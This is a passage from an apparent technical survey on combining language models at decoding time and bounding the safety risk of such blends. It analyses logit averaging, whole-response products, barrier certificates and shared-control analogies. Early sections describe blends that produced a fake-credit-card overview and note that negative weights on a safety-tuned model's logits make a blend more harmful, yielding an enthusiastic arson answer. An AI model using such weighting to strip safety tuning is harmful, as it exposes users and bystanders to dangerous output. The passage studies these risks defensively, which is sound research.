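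One safety demonstration used a 7-billion-parameter chat model and a prompt asking how to make a fake credit card. The reference model's response gave instructions and the aligned model's response warned against it, so only one component was safe on this prompt. At $\lambda = 1/6$, the blend's response disavowed crime but gave a general overview anyway. At $\lambda = 10$, the response contained a warning but began to lose coherence. Because this was a single prompt, it illustrates the range of behaviour but doesn't measure how often each kind occurs.

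Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to several models, each trained for its own reward, in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*. Their method, multi-objective decoding, picks the token with the highest weighted sum of logits at each step. Their main theorem identifies the best whole response, which they approximate by searching greedily, one token at a time. They expect little loss from this approximation, but list it among the method's limitations.

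In one test, they combined 7-billion-parameter models trained separately for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Combining them with equal weights gave an overall reward 12.8 per cent higher than averaging their parameters. Retraining a model on the weighted reward balanced harmlessness and humour better, but took more computation.

They also combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one trained for safety and one for general quality. Higher scores are better on every test except Toxigen, which measures toxic output.

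| | Toxigen | Coding | Mathematics | Other reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model | 5 | 41.7 | 33 | 49.1 |
| Safety model | 0 | 26.2 | 45.5 | 48.3 |
| General model | 1.1 | 27.4 | 49.5 | 49.4 |
| Blend, nearly equal weights | 0.01 | 22.0 | 48.5 | 55.7 |
| Blend, 75% coding, 10% safety, 15% general | 0.58 | 45.1 | 44 | 53.0 |

All three components were fairly safe by the Toxigen measure, and both blends scored within the components' range. On coding, however, the nearly equal blend scored worse than every component, and the other blend scored better than every component. A per-response mixture could not score outside the range, because its score is always an average of its components' scores. The toxicity scores of token-by-token blends could also fall outside the range, so the low scores here are evidence only about these models and prompts.

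Negative weights can make the blend less safe. Shi and colleagues tuned one model on answers that people had rated better and another on answers rated safer. With a weight of 5 on the first and −4 on the second, the blend scored −14.9 for harmlessness, compared with −8.3 for the first model alone. It also gave an enthusiastic answer to a question about arson. Anyone who can read a safety-tuned model's logits can therefore use them to make another model more harmful.

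Shi and colleagues also prove that, with imperfectly trained models, the loss of reward is at most $2e^{C}L$, where $C$ limits how far the models are from the reference and $L$ is the largest error in any response's log-probability. This guarantee covers the whole-response product, not its token-level approximation. $L$ also covers responses that a model would almost never write, and errors add up over a response, so an error of 0.01 per token could reach 5 over 500 tokens.

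Later researchers have applied the method to image generators. *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) criticises earlier methods of this kind for dropping terms, which introduces errors that are hard to quantify. Its own method defines the training objective for each step of image generation, so multiplying the models' distributions at each step gives the exact optimum for that objective. This solution is hard to use for text because safety rules usually apply to the finished response.

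### An optimal compromise can break a limit

Even the exact optimum for a weighted sum of rewards may violate a safety constraint, because a high score on one reward can make up for a low score on another. Suppose a response must score at least 0.5 on both privacy and medical safety. A response that scores 1.0 on privacy and 0.2 on medical safety averages 0.6, while one that scores 0.55 on both averages 0.55. With equal weights, the first response ranks higher even though it fails on medical safety.

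*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) measures how much the choice of weight matters. The experiment sampled several responses from one model, without blending, and kept the one with the highest helpfulness minus $\lambda$ times its cost in harm. When $\lambda$ was below a certain value, the average cost exceeded the limit. Above that value, the responses met the limit but gave up more helpfulness than necessary. The paper's method estimates this threshold. A weight that expresses a user's preference between helpfulness and caution won't necessarily be high enough to meet the limit.

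Blending adds a complication, because the weight $w$ changes two things at once. Suppose $\pi_1$ is optimal for a reward $r$ and $\pi_2$ for the negative of a cost $c$. Their product is then optimal for $r - \lambda c$ with $\lambda = (1-w)/w$, but with a penalty of $\beta/w$ instead of $\beta$. At $w = 1/4$, for example, $\lambda$ is 3 and the penalty is four times as strong. To change $\lambda$ alone, a developer needs the reference model as well:

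$$z_1 + \lambda\,(z_2 - z_{\text{ref}})$$

At the level of whole responses, the corresponding product is exactly optimal for $r - \lambda c$ with the original penalty.

Some newer methods change the objective. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) maximises one reward and sets minimum levels for the others, with weights that depend on those levels. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the weighted sum but chooses each block of tokens to score best under the least favourable weighting. This guards against a badly chosen weight, but even the best result may still miss a required minimum.

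### One constant or an overlap at every prefix

Let $\pi_\times$ be the whole-response product, which is what the theory recommends:

$$\pi_\times(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_1(y \mid x)^{w}\,\pi_2(y \mid x)^{1-w}}{\Omega(x)}, \qquad \Omega(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_1(y \mid x)^{w}\,\pi_2(y \mid x)^{1-w}$$

The constant $\Omega(x)$ is the overlap of the two policies' distributions over whole responses. Logit averaging divides by the next-token overlap $Z(s_t)$ at every prefix instead:

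$$\pi_{\text{log}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_1(y \mid x)^{w}\,\pi_2(y \mid x)^{1-w}}{Z(s_1)\,Z(s_2)\cdots Z(s_T)}$$

The whole-response product and logit averaging have the same numerator for each response but different denominators. The whole-response product divides every response by the same constant, which leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. Logit averaging divides each response by the overlaps along its own path, which raises the relative probability of responses that pass through points where the policies disagree. For example, suppose one response meets an overlap of 0.1 at one prefix and 1 at all others, while a second response meets an overlap of 1 everywhere. Logit averaging makes the first response ten times more probable relative to the second than the whole-response product does.

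The exact product can also be written one token at a time. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) does this for a single policy: a prefix's probability under the KL-regularised optimum is proportional to its original probability times the average of $e^{R/\beta}$ over its possible completions, where $R$ is the reward of the finished response. Each token's probability therefore depends on everything that might follow it. For two policies, define the future overlap $\Omega(s)$ as the overlap of their distributions over everything that can follow the prefix $s$. It equals 1 for a finished response, and otherwise

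$$\Omega(s) = \sum_a \pi_1(a \mid s)^{w}\,\pi_2(a \mid s)^{1-w}\,\Omega(sa)$$

The exact next-token rule is then

$$\pi_\times(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_1(a \mid s)^{w}\,\pi_2(a \mid s)^{1-w}\;\Omega(sa)}{\Omega(s)}$$

Logit averaging leaves out $\Omega(sa)$, the factor that lowers a token's probability if the policies will disagree after it. Computing this factor exactly would require a sum over every possible continuation, so both decoding methods average logits instead.

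The two products are identical if the future overlap is the same after every available token. This happens, for instance, when each policy's choice at a position doesn't depend on the earlier tokens. *Evidence-Aligned Local Composition of Discrete Experts for Sequence Restoration* (2026) uses such models, and its combined distribution splits into separate factors for each position. A language model's predictions depend heavily on earlier tokens, so the two products usually differ for language models.

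### A limit on the exact product's risk

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that the two policies, each writing alone, produce a response in the forbidden set $F$. Hölder's inequality states that, for non-negative numbers $a_y$ and $b_y$,

$$\sum_y a_y^{w}\,b_y^{1-w} \;\le\; \Big(\sum_y a_y\Big)^{w}\Big(\sum_y b_y\Big)^{1-w}$$

Applying this to the forbidden responses and dividing by $\Omega(x)$ gives

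$$\pi_\times(F \mid x) \;\le\; \frac{p_1^{\,w}\,p_2^{\,1-w}}{\Omega(x)}$$

The numerator is the weighted geometric mean of the two risks. If either policy never produces a forbidden response, neither does the product. The product suppresses any response to which either policy gives a low probability, so researchers also use it to stop fused models from copying protected text. But if the two policies' risks are only kept below a limit $\delta$, rather than at zero, the product may have a risk of up to $\delta/\Omega(x)$.

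For long responses, this bound can be too loose to be useful. If the overlap is 0.99 at every prefix, the two policies are almost indistinguishable at each token, yet their overlap over a 500-token response is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.0066. The bound then allows the product to have up to about 152 times the components' risk. The two products are identical in this case, so the token-level shortcut does not cause the looseness.

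The tablet example shows that the product can reach the bound. Suppose policy A now writes "2 tablets" with probability 0.99 and "1 tablet" otherwise, then "2 times" with probability 0.99 and "4 times" otherwise, whatever the first number was. Policy B swaps the probabilities in both choices. Each policy prescribes 8 tablets with probability $0.99 \times 0.01$, or 0.99 per cent. Their overlap with equal weights is 0.0396, so the bound is $0.0099/0.0396 = 25$ per cent, and the product prescribes 8 tablets exactly that often. Logit averaging gives the same result because each policy ignores the first number when choosing the second, so computing the product exactly would not protect a patient here.

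A similar bound holds for logit averaging. The numerator is the same, but the denominator is the smallest product of overlaps along any forbidden response. A single prefix with little overlap is enough to weaken the bound.

### When the only common ground is forbidden

In the next example, the whole-response product is nearly as safe as its components, but logit averaging is not. Two models, blended with equal weights, answer a risky request. Each opens with D with probability 0.9 or C with probability 0.1. D declines and ends the response, while C starts to comply. After C, each model gives the forbidden token a probability of 0.1 and gives the remaining 0.9 to a safe token that the other model never uses.

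Each model alone produces the forbidden response with probability $0.1 \times 0.1$, or 1 per cent. Both models give the first token the same probabilities, so logit averaging also chooses C 10 per cent of the time. After C, each safe token has probability 0 under one of the models, so the geometric mean of its two probabilities is 0. Only the forbidden token has a nonzero geometric mean, $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.1} = 0.1$. Dividing by the overlap, also 0.1, raises its probability to 1, so every response that starts with C ends with the forbidden token.

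For the whole-response product, the numerators are 0.9 for D and 0.01 for the forbidden response. They sum to 0.91, so the forbidden response has probability $0.01/0.91$, or about 1.1 per cent, which equals the Hölder bound. The table gives all the probabilities in per cent.

| Response | First model | Second model | Whole-response product | Logit averaging | Linear blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
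| D | 90 | 90 | 98.9 | 90 | 90 |
| C, then the forbidden token | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 10 | 1 |
| C, then the first model's safe token | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| C, then the second model's safe token | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |

The difference comes from the future overlap, which is 1 after D and 0.1 after C, so the exact rule makes C much less likely at the first token. Logit averaging uses only the next-token probabilities, which don't show the disagreement until C is already part of the prefix. The linear blend has a risk of only 1 per cent here, so averaging logits can be much more dangerous than averaging probabilities.

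Any weight $w$ strictly between 0 and 1 gives the same 10 per cent. Real models rarely give a token a probability of exactly 0, but small probabilities help only a little. If each model gives the other's safe token a probability of 0.0001, the risk is still 8.4 per cent. A shared safe token helps much more. If both models move 0.4 of their probability from their private safe tokens to a common one, the risk falls to 2 per cent. Two models trained to avoid a topic in the same way are therefore safer to combine than two equally cautious models that avoid it in different ways.

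The whole-response product can also be riskier than logit averaging. This happens if the opening probabilities stay the same but D begins a refusal that the models usually word differently. Each model uses a shared wording 10 per cent of the time and its own wording otherwise, so the overlap after D is 0.1. After C, both give the forbidden token 0.1 and the same safe token 0.9, so the overlap there is 1. Logit averaging keeps the risk at 1 per cent. Before normalisation, the whole-response product gives refusals a weight of 0.09, the forbidden response 0.01 and the safe answer 0.09, so its risk is $0.01/0.19$, or 5.3 per cent.

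In the reversed example, the exact product lowers the probability of a refusal because the models word their refusals differently. This could matter in practice, since there are many ways to decline a request, while two models may have learned the same dangerous recipe from the same source. Which product is safer depends on whether the models disagree more in their safe responses or after the openings that lead to harm.

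### Correcting for future disagreement

Reinforcement-learning researchers studied the missing factor before it became an issue for language models. In *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2019), Hunt, Barreto and colleagues asked how to combine policies trained on two tasks into a policy for a weighted average of the rewards. Their policies earn a bonus for randomness, weighted by a constant $\alpha$. Each action then has a probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, where the action value $Q$ is the expected future reward, including later bonuses, from taking that action and then acting optimally.

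A simple way to combine the policies is to average their action values, which amounts to averaging logits. Hunt and colleagues call this "compositional optimism". Each action value assumes that its own policy will control all later actions, so the average assumes that the agent can follow both policies at once. It never underestimates the true value, and it overestimates most where the policies will later diverge. Their divergence correction subtracts the error:

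$$Q^*(s,a) = w\,Q_1(s,a) + (1-w)\,Q_2(s,a) - C(s,a)$$

They define $C$ recursively, from the overlap of the two policies at the next state and the corrections that apply after it. In text, each token leads to exactly one new prefix, so if later rewards are not discounted, the definition reduces to $C(s,a) = -\alpha \ln \Omega(sa)$. The correction restores the factor that logit averaging leaves out. In the example with C and D, with $\alpha = 1$, the correction is 0 for D and 2.3 for C, which lowers the probability of C from 10 to 1.1 per cent.

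Hunt and colleagues built tasks on which the uncorrected method performs poorly. In one, a simulated point moves around a square with three targets. The first target gives a reward of 1 on the first task and nothing on the second, the second target does the reverse, and the third gives 0.75 on both. With the tasks weighted equally, the third target is best, averaging 0.75 compared with 0.5 for each of the others. But the first two targets lie in roughly the same direction, so both policies initially favour moving that way, and the averaged policy does too. The corrected policy accounts for their later disagreement and goes to the third target. The correction also beat plain averaging on tasks with a simulated robot arm, a jumping ball and a four-legged walker.

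They compared it with a more cautious method that scores each action by its value under whichever existing policy would do better on the combined task. The resulting policy always earns at least as much combined reward as the better of the two originals. But it can miss a good compromise that neither original would reach, as it did on the point task.

The correction takes a lot of computation because a network must learn it for each pair of policies and for every weight, and the difficulty grows with the number of policies. A shortcut that learns it only for equal weights and rescales it by $4w(1-w)$ did almost as well on most tasks. For text, the network would have to predict how far two language models will disagree over all possible continuations of any prefix. Even a perfect correction would only produce the whole-response product, which carries the risks shown in the tablet and refusal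 examples.

### Sampling from the whole-response product

The exact product does not require a learned correction if the system can discard finished responses. It can draw a response from the per-response mixture and accept it with probability

$$\frac{\pi_1(y \mid x)^{w}\,\pi_2(y \mid x)^{1-w}}{w\,\pi_1(y \mid x) + (1-w)\,\pi_2(y \mid x)}$$

or otherwise try again. This fraction never exceeds 1, because a geometric mean is never greater than the corresponding arithmetic mean. Accepted responses follow $\pi_\times$ exactly, and the share of accepted responses is $\Omega(x)$. (Consensus sampling also accepts or rejects finished responses, but by a different test.) In the example with C and D, the system needs 1.1 attempts on average. For the 500-token response with an overlap of 0.99 at every prefix, it needs about 152.

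Sequential Monte Carlo reduces the waste by comparing unfinished responses. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) uses it to combine one language model with checks on grammar and meaning. Chan and colleagues use it to combine several language models. Their algorithm keeps a set of partial responses, called particles, all with equal weight at first. It extends each particle by one token, drawn by logit averaging when the target is the product, and multiplies the particle's weight by the overlap $Z(s)$ at the prefix before that token. When the weights become too uneven, it redraws the whole set, so heavy particles are copied and light ones tend to disappear. At the end, a particle's weight determines its chance of becoming the output.

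A particle's weight is thus the product of the overlaps along its path, which is the quantity that logit averaging wrongly divides by. In the example with C and D, a particle that starts with C soon has a tenth of the weight of one that starts with D. With one particle, the method is the same as logit averaging and has a risk of 10 per cent. Two particles reduce the risk to 2.6 per cent and ten reduce it to 1.2 per cent, close to the exact value of 1.1 per cent.

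The physicist-and-author experiment by Chan and colleagues shows that the gap also occurs outside invented examples. The whole-response product closely matched GPT-2's scores under the combined prompt, while the token-level product's correlation with those scores was not statistically distinguishable from zero. However, the whole-response scores cover only 200 completions, all chosen by a search that the token-level product guided.

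They then tested the method with ten particles on Llama, Qwen and Phi models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Some systems combined two different models under the same prompt, and others combined one model's predictions under two different prompts. These are the results for Llama with two prompts, as the percentage of probability on correct answers:

| Task | Better single prompt | Whole-response product | Whole-response average |
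|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 37.1 | 41.2 | 37.5 |
| Writing database queries | 36.9 | 41.9 | 39.3 |
| Following a data format | 86.1 | 88.9 | 86.9 |
| School mathematics | 73.6 | 78.1 | 73.4 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.3 | 54.5 | 49.7 |

Llama gave the most favourable results. Across the three models and five tasks, the product of two prompts beat the better of the two prompts in 8 of 15 cases. In school mathematics, it raised Phi's accuracy from 15.4 to 33.1 per cent but lowered Qwen's from 84.8 to 77.2 per cent. It never beat the better prompt on multiple-choice questions.

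The product concentrates probability on whatever its components share. It can therefore be more accurate than either component when two prompts lead to different mistakes but the same correct answer. It can also be more dangerous than either when two cautious models have different safe continuations but the same harmful one. Chan and colleagues measured only correctness, so their results don't show which situation is more common in responses to dangerous requests.

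The particles themselves seem to have raised scores modestly. For Phi on word sorting, the product scored 26.2 per cent with plain logit averaging and 28.5 per cent with ten particles, and the confidence intervals overlap slightly. In the format task, a Llama response took 0.33 seconds with the model alone, 1.93 with token-level blending and 4.62 with ten particles. Combining models with different vocabularies took 76 to 155 seconds, because the algorithm then works byte by byte. The number of samples needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence from the exact product to the distribution that supplies the samples, so the correction needs the most samples where logit averaging is furthest from the product it is meant to approximate.

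## Conditions that keep every blend safe

Logit averaging can be corrected to sample from the product of the models' whole-response distributions, but that product can itself break a safety limit. A more direct approach is to require each model to be safe at every prefix the blend can reach, including prefixes the model would not produce on its own.

### Rules that must never be broken

Let $G$ be a set of prefixes that includes the prompt and contains no text that breaks the rule. Suppose that, from any prefix in $G$, both policies give probability 0 to every token that would lead outside $G$. Then no linear blend leaves $G$, because each token it samples has positive probability under at least one policy and so keeps the response in $G$. This holds even if the weights change at every token, or if someone chooses the model for each token with the aim of breaking the rule.

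The condition applies to every prefix in $G$, including those that only the other policy would write. The tablet policies fail it because $G$ would have to include A's opening "2 tablets", which B continues with "4 times".

Logit averaging gives a token probability 0 if either policy does. The blend can therefore produce only responses that both policies could produce alone, so it never breaks the rule if at least one of the policies never does. But at every prefix the blend reaches, both policies must give at least one common token a nonzero probability. Otherwise the formula divides by zero, and the decoder needs a fallback that also obeys the rule. Handing control to the less safe policy would lose the guarantee.

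Softmax never produces a probability of exactly 0, so these results apply only if the decoder removes forbidden tokens. If a program can identify those tokens, a developer can filter the blend directly. For many safety rules, no such filter is possible, and the realistic aim is to limit the probability of a violation.

### A shared bound on risk

Let $V$ assign a non-negative number to every prefix, with $V = 1$ once the text has broken the rule. At every other prefix $s$ that the blend can reach, suppose that the next token doesn't raise $V$ in expectation under either policy:

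$$\sum_a \pi_i(a \mid s)\,V(sa) \le V(s) \qquad \text{for } i = 1, 2$$

Then every linear blend breaks the rule with probability at most $V(x)$, the value at the prompt.

To prove this, let $\alpha(s)$ be the weight on the first policy at prefix $s$. The blend's expected next value is a weighted average of two numbers that are both at most $V(s)$:

$$\alpha(s)\sum_a \pi_1(a \mid s)\,V(sa) + \big(1-\alpha(s)\big)\sum_a \pi_2(a \mid s)\,V(sa) \le V(s)$$

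The expected value of $V$ therefore never rises from one token to the next. If we stop each response at its first violation, or at its end when there is none, the expected final value of $V$ is at most $V(x)$. The final value is 1 in every response that breaks the rule and at least 0 in all others, so its expected value is also at least the probability of a violation. That probability is therefore at most $V(x)$, however the weights vary with the text.

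The same function must satisfy the condition for both policies. Each policy has its own risk function, which is the probability that it will break the rule if it writes the rest of the response. This function satisfies the condition for that policy, but it may still rise when the other policy writes a token.

Working backwards and taking the larger of the two policies' expected values at each prefix gives the smallest shared bound $V$ for the bleach label. After "Always dilute with", the second policy writes "ammonia" with probability 0.64, so $V$ is 0.64 there. The first policy opens with "Always" 99 per cent of the time, so $V$ is $0.99 \times 0.64 = 0.63$ at the start. A blend that uses the first policy for the opening and the second for the last word has exactly this risk. If the second policy had the first policy's probabilities after "Always dilute with", the bound would fall to $0.99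 \times 0.04$, or 4.0 per cent, and every linear blend would meet the 5 per cent limit.

This backward calculation gives the risk under the worst possible choice of model at each token. A shared bound below the limit therefore exists if and only if every linear blend, including blends whose weights change, meets the limit.

Control theorists call such a function a common barrier certificate. Anand, Jagtap and Zamani (2021), in *Verification of Switched Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates*, apply it to physical systems that move randomly and switch between modes. They let the function rise, in expectation, by up to $c$ per unit of time. If the function starts at $\gamma$ or below, the probability of reaching an unsafe region within time $T$ is at most $\gamma + cT$, whatever the order of switching. They warn that a common certificate may be impossible to find or may give loose bounds.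 If the system switches at random with known rates, they use a separate certificate for each mode instead.

The matching step for text is to fix the weight and require only that $V$ not rise under that blend. With equal weights, this lowers the bound for the bleach label from 63 per cent to the true risk of 17 per cent, but the result then applies only to equal weights.

A shared bound doesn't protect logit averaging. In the example with C and D, the two models share a bound of 1 per cent, but logit averaging has a risk of 10 per cent. Hölder's inequality shows how much $V$ can rise in one step:

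$$\sum_a \pi_{\text{log}}(a \mid s)\,V(sa) \le \frac{V(s)}{Z(s)}$$

Requiring each policy's expected next value to be at most $Z(s)\,V(s)$ instead of $V(s)$ repairs the bound. This stricter condition gives exactly 10 per cent for C and D.

### Bounds on the risk of each token

A simpler test uses the hazard, the probability that the next token breaks the rule when the text so far has not. Suppose the hazard is at most $h$ under both policies at every prefix the blend can reach. A linear blend's hazard is an average of the two, so it is also at most $h$, and over $T$ tokens

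$$\text{risk} \le 1 - (1-h)^T \le hT$$

With $h = 0.00001$ and 1,000 tokens, the risk is at most about 1 per cent. This matches the bound Anand and colleagues prove, with $V = 0$ before any violation, so $\gamma = 0$ and $c = h$.

For logit averaging, the hazard can be as high as $h/Z(s)$, where $Z(s)$ is the overlap at prefix $s$. If the overlap is 0.5 at every prefix, the bound for 1,000 tokens doubles to about 2 per cent. If the overlap is 0.001 at ten prefixes and 1 at the rest, the hazard could be 1 per cent at each of those ten, which raises the bound to over 10 per cent.

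With an overlap of 0.99 at every prefix, the permitted hazard rises by only 1 per cent, but the Hölder bound becomes too loose to be useful for a long response. The hazard bound is tighter because it requires a stronger assumption, that the hazard of both policies is limited at every prefix the blend can reach. The Hölder bound uses only each policy's risk when it writes alone.

Hazard limits work well for rules that a single token can break almost anywhere, such as a ban on certain words. They work badly when the danger depends on how parts of the text combine. After "Always dilute with", even the first policy has a hazard of 4 per cent, so no limit $h$ below 4 per cent holds at every prefix. A shared bound can allow such a prefix if both policies are unlikely to produce it.

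### How extra cost accumulates

Instead of bounding the worst case, one can calculate exactly how much cost a blend adds. The tool is the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved for rewards that count less the later they arrive. For text, let $J_1(s)$ be the expected remaining cost if the first policy writes everything after prefix $s$. The advantage of a token is the change it makes to the expected total:

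$$A_1(s,a) = c(s,a) + J_1(sa) - J_1(s)$$

With costs, a positive advantage is bad. Now add up the advantages along a response written by any policy $\pi$. Each $J_1(sa)$ cancels with the $-J_1$ term of the next token, which leaves the response's total cost minus $J_1(x)$. Taking expectations gives the lemma:

$$J_\pi(x) - J_1(x) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_1(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

In a linear blend, the tokens drawn from the first policy have an average advantage of zero at every prefix, so only the second policy's tokens matter:

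$$J_{\text{lin}}(x) - J_1(x) = (1-w)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{lin}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} g(s_t)\Big], \qquad g(s) = \sum_a \pi_2(a \mid s)\,A_1(s,a)$$

If $g$ is at most $\varepsilon$ at every reachable prefix, the blend adds at most $(1-w)\,\varepsilon\,T$ to the first policy's cost. Small harms can therefore build up in proportion to the response's length.

Tests of individual policies go wrong because the expectation is over the blend's prefixes. For the bleach label, let the cost be 1 for the dangerous instruction and 0 otherwise. The table shows how the second policy's tokens change the risk, in percentage points, when the first policy writes the rest.

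| Prefix | Change in risk | How often the equal blend reaches it | How often the second policy reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the label | −3.92 | 100% | 100% |
| "Always dilute with" | +60 | 50% | 1% |
| Expected total | | +26.08 | −3.32 |

The first policy's risk is 3.96 per cent. Measured on the blend's responses, the second policy adds 26.08 points. Half of the blend's tokens come from the second policy, so the blend's risk is $3.96 + 26.08/2 = 17$ per cent. Measured on its own responses, however, the second policy appears to reduce the risk by 3.32 points. It behaves the same way at each prefix in both columns, but the blend reaches the dangerous prefix 50 times as often as the second policy does alone.

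Kakade and Langford call this a "measure mismatch": a policy can look good on average over the states it usually visits but do badly at states that matter to another policy. They propose training from a broader spread of starting states. The equivalent for blends is to sample prefixes from the blend and test how each policy continues them. A benchmark that supplies only the user's request tests each policy only from the start of the response.

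The central requirement is thus safety on off-path prefixes, which a policy's own responses can't establish.

Kakade and Langford used the lemma to analyse an algorithm that improves a policy by linearly blending in a small share $\alpha$ of a new one at every state. The expected gain is a term proportional to the new policy's average advantage at states the old policy visits, minus a penalty for states reached after the new policy has acted. The chance that the new policy has supplied none of the first $t$ actions is $(1-\alpha)^t$. With a 1 per cent share, that chance is below 1 per cent after 500 tokens, so tests on the old policy's text cover little of a long response even when the blend heavily favours the old policy.

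*Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (2025) describes the lemma as the basis of several reinforcement learning methods, including PPO, which developers often use to train language models on human preferences. The paper also derives bounds for mixed policies, and these bounds depend on the square of the new policy's share.

*Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) compares a learner with an expert over a fixed number of steps. The bound on how much worse the learner performs grows with the number of steps if researchers measure disagreement at the expert's states, but if they measure it at the learner's states, the bound depends instead on how much harm a single mistake can do when the expert takes over afterwards. For a blend, that harm is small if each policy can rescue a response that the other has started badly.

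### Switching between stable systems

Engineers face a similar problem when a machine switches between controllers. A system is stable if it returns to rest after a disturbance. Lin and Antsaklis (2009) explain in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems* that switching between stable systems can make the whole system diverge, and that careful switching between unstable systems can make the whole system stable.

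For example, let the state be two numbers, $(x, y)$, with $(0, 0)$ as rest. The first system changes $(x, y)$ to $(2y, 0)$ and the second changes it to $(0, 2x)$. Each system alone reaches rest within two steps. If they alternate from $(1, 1)$, the state goes to $(2, 0)$, $(0, 4)$, $(8, 0)$ and $(0, 16)$, and keeps growing. Averaging their outputs doesn't help, because it changes $(x, y)$ to $(y, x)$, which never brings the state closer to rest.

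The standard proof of stability uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that falls as the system moves towards rest. Each of these two systems has one, but they don't share one. If systems do share a Lyapunov function, it falls whichever system is active, so they remain stable when switched in any order. The bound $V$ plays the same role for text, with risk in place of energy. Linear systems that are each stable also remain stable under switching if the order in which they act makes no difference, but the order of words in a text usually does make a difference.

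For linear systems, Lin and Antsaklis report that the converse also holds, so a system that is stable under every order of switching has a common Lyapunov function. That function may be complicated, and they give an example of two systems that are stable under any switching but share no quadratic Lyapunov function, the simplest kind. Similarly, failing to find a simple shared risk bound doesn't prove that two policies are unsafe to blend.

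They also state that stability under arbitrary switching is equivalent to stability under every changing weighted average of the systems. Linear blends of models have the same property. At any prefix, a blend's expected next value of $V$ is the weighted average of the models' expected next values, so it is highest when one model has all the weight. The worst linear blend therefore switches between models, using one at each prefix.

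Without a shared function, engineers can require each system to run for a minimum period, called a dwell time, before the next switch. A dwell time of two steps is enough in the example above. *Compositional Construction of Control Barrier Certificates for Large-Scale Stochastic Switched Systems* (2020) combines dwell times with several barrier certificates to bound the probability of reaching an unsafe region.

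The text equivalent of a dwell time would be to let each model write several sentences before the other takes over. This reduces the number of handovers but doesn't make any of them safe, and one handover after "Always dilute with" is enough to produce the dangerous label. Dwell times work because disturbances die away in a stable system, whereas a prefix keeps every earlier token.

### Averaging commands and averaging probabilities

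In shared control, a person and a computer steer a wheelchair or robot together. A common method takes a weighted average of their commands at each moment. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, points out that two safe commands can average to an unsafe one. If the person plans to pass an obstacle on the left and the computer plans to pass on the right, equal weights steer the vehicle into it. Weighting the computer heavily overrides the person's safe choice, and weighting the person heavily leaves them without assistance.

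Trautman's alternative is to keep several possible routes for each party and choose the most probable combination. In the obstacle example, the computer's second-best route also goes left, so the vehicle follows a path close to the person's. The argument was purely theoretical. In *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (Trautman, 2016), he added that it can be very hard to predict when averaging will cause a collision.

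Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, confirmed the effect in simulation by automatically searching for situations in which a shared robot arm fails. When the person and the robot aimed for opposite sides of an obstacle, averaging their commands caused collisions even with nearly perfect human input, although each path was safe on its own. Another method avoided these collisions by using the person's input only to infer the goal and letting the robot's policy determine the motion. Fontaine and Nikolaidis also reproduced generated scenarios on a real arm with a joystick.

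These collisions involve averaged actions, whereas a linear blend averages probabilities. Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control*, note that there may be no single command between "up" and "right", but the probabilities of choosing each can always be blended. A linear blend of "left" and "right" picks one or the other, so it avoids the obstacle at that step. However, it chooses again at the next step and may undo the first turn.

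Logit averaging can behave more like averaged commands. Suppose one policy steers about 30 degrees left and the other about 30 degrees right, each following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. The obstacle occupies every direction within 10 degrees of straight ahead. These are the chances of steering into it:

| Method | Chance of steering into the obstacle |
|---|---|
| Either policy alone | 2.3% |
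| Linear blend | 2.3% |
| Logit averaging | 68% |
| Averaging two sampled angles | 84% |

The normalised product of the two distributions is a normal distribution centred straight ahead. Trautman proves a closely related result, that averaging commands is equivalent to choosing the peak of a product of two normal distributions. Unlike directions, tokens have no natural order, but the mechanism is the same as in the example with C and D.

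### Designing one policy to make the blend safe

If one policy is fixed, a developer can design the other so that the blend is safe. Jansen, Cubuktepe and Topcu (2016), in *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees*, do this for a wheelchair. They estimate the user's strategy from recorded commands, as a probability for each move in each state. The system blends it linearly with a computer's strategy, using weights that depend on the state. An optimisation program looks for a computer strategy that makes the blend meet a formal specification while changing the user's behaviour as little as possible. The specification applies to the blend, so the user's strategy doesn't have to be safe.

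In a two-decision example from the same paper, the probability of reaching a bad state must not exceed 0.21, and a user who chooses at random would reach one with probability 0.25. With equal weights, the computer may choose the riskier action at each decision at most 8 per cent of the time. If the user's weight falls to 0.1, the computer may choose it up to 27 per cent of the time. If the user's weight exceeds 0.582 at both decisions, no computer strategy can meet the limit.

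In the wheelchair test, the user had to cross a grid of 64 cells without hitting a robotic vacuum cleaner. The specification required a success probability of at least 0.7. One participant's estimated strategy was unsafe by this measure, with a probability of 0.546, while the computer's strategy achieved 0.906. Blending the two gave 0.747, which met the specification.

Cubuktepe and colleagues later improved the search by using occupancy measures. On the same task, their method changed the user's probabilities by at most 0.03, compared with 0.15 for the earlier method. They assume the user doesn't adapt to the computer's help, which is doubtful for people. A language model with fixed parameters satisfies the assumption, because its next-token probabilities depend only on the prefix.

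Scale is the main obstacle for text. Their largest grid, with 40,000 states, took 28 minutes to solve, and even a very short text has far more possible prefixes than that grid had states. This exact design is therefore impractical for free text, but it could work for short outputs with few options, such as the tablet instructions.

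## Refusals in blended models

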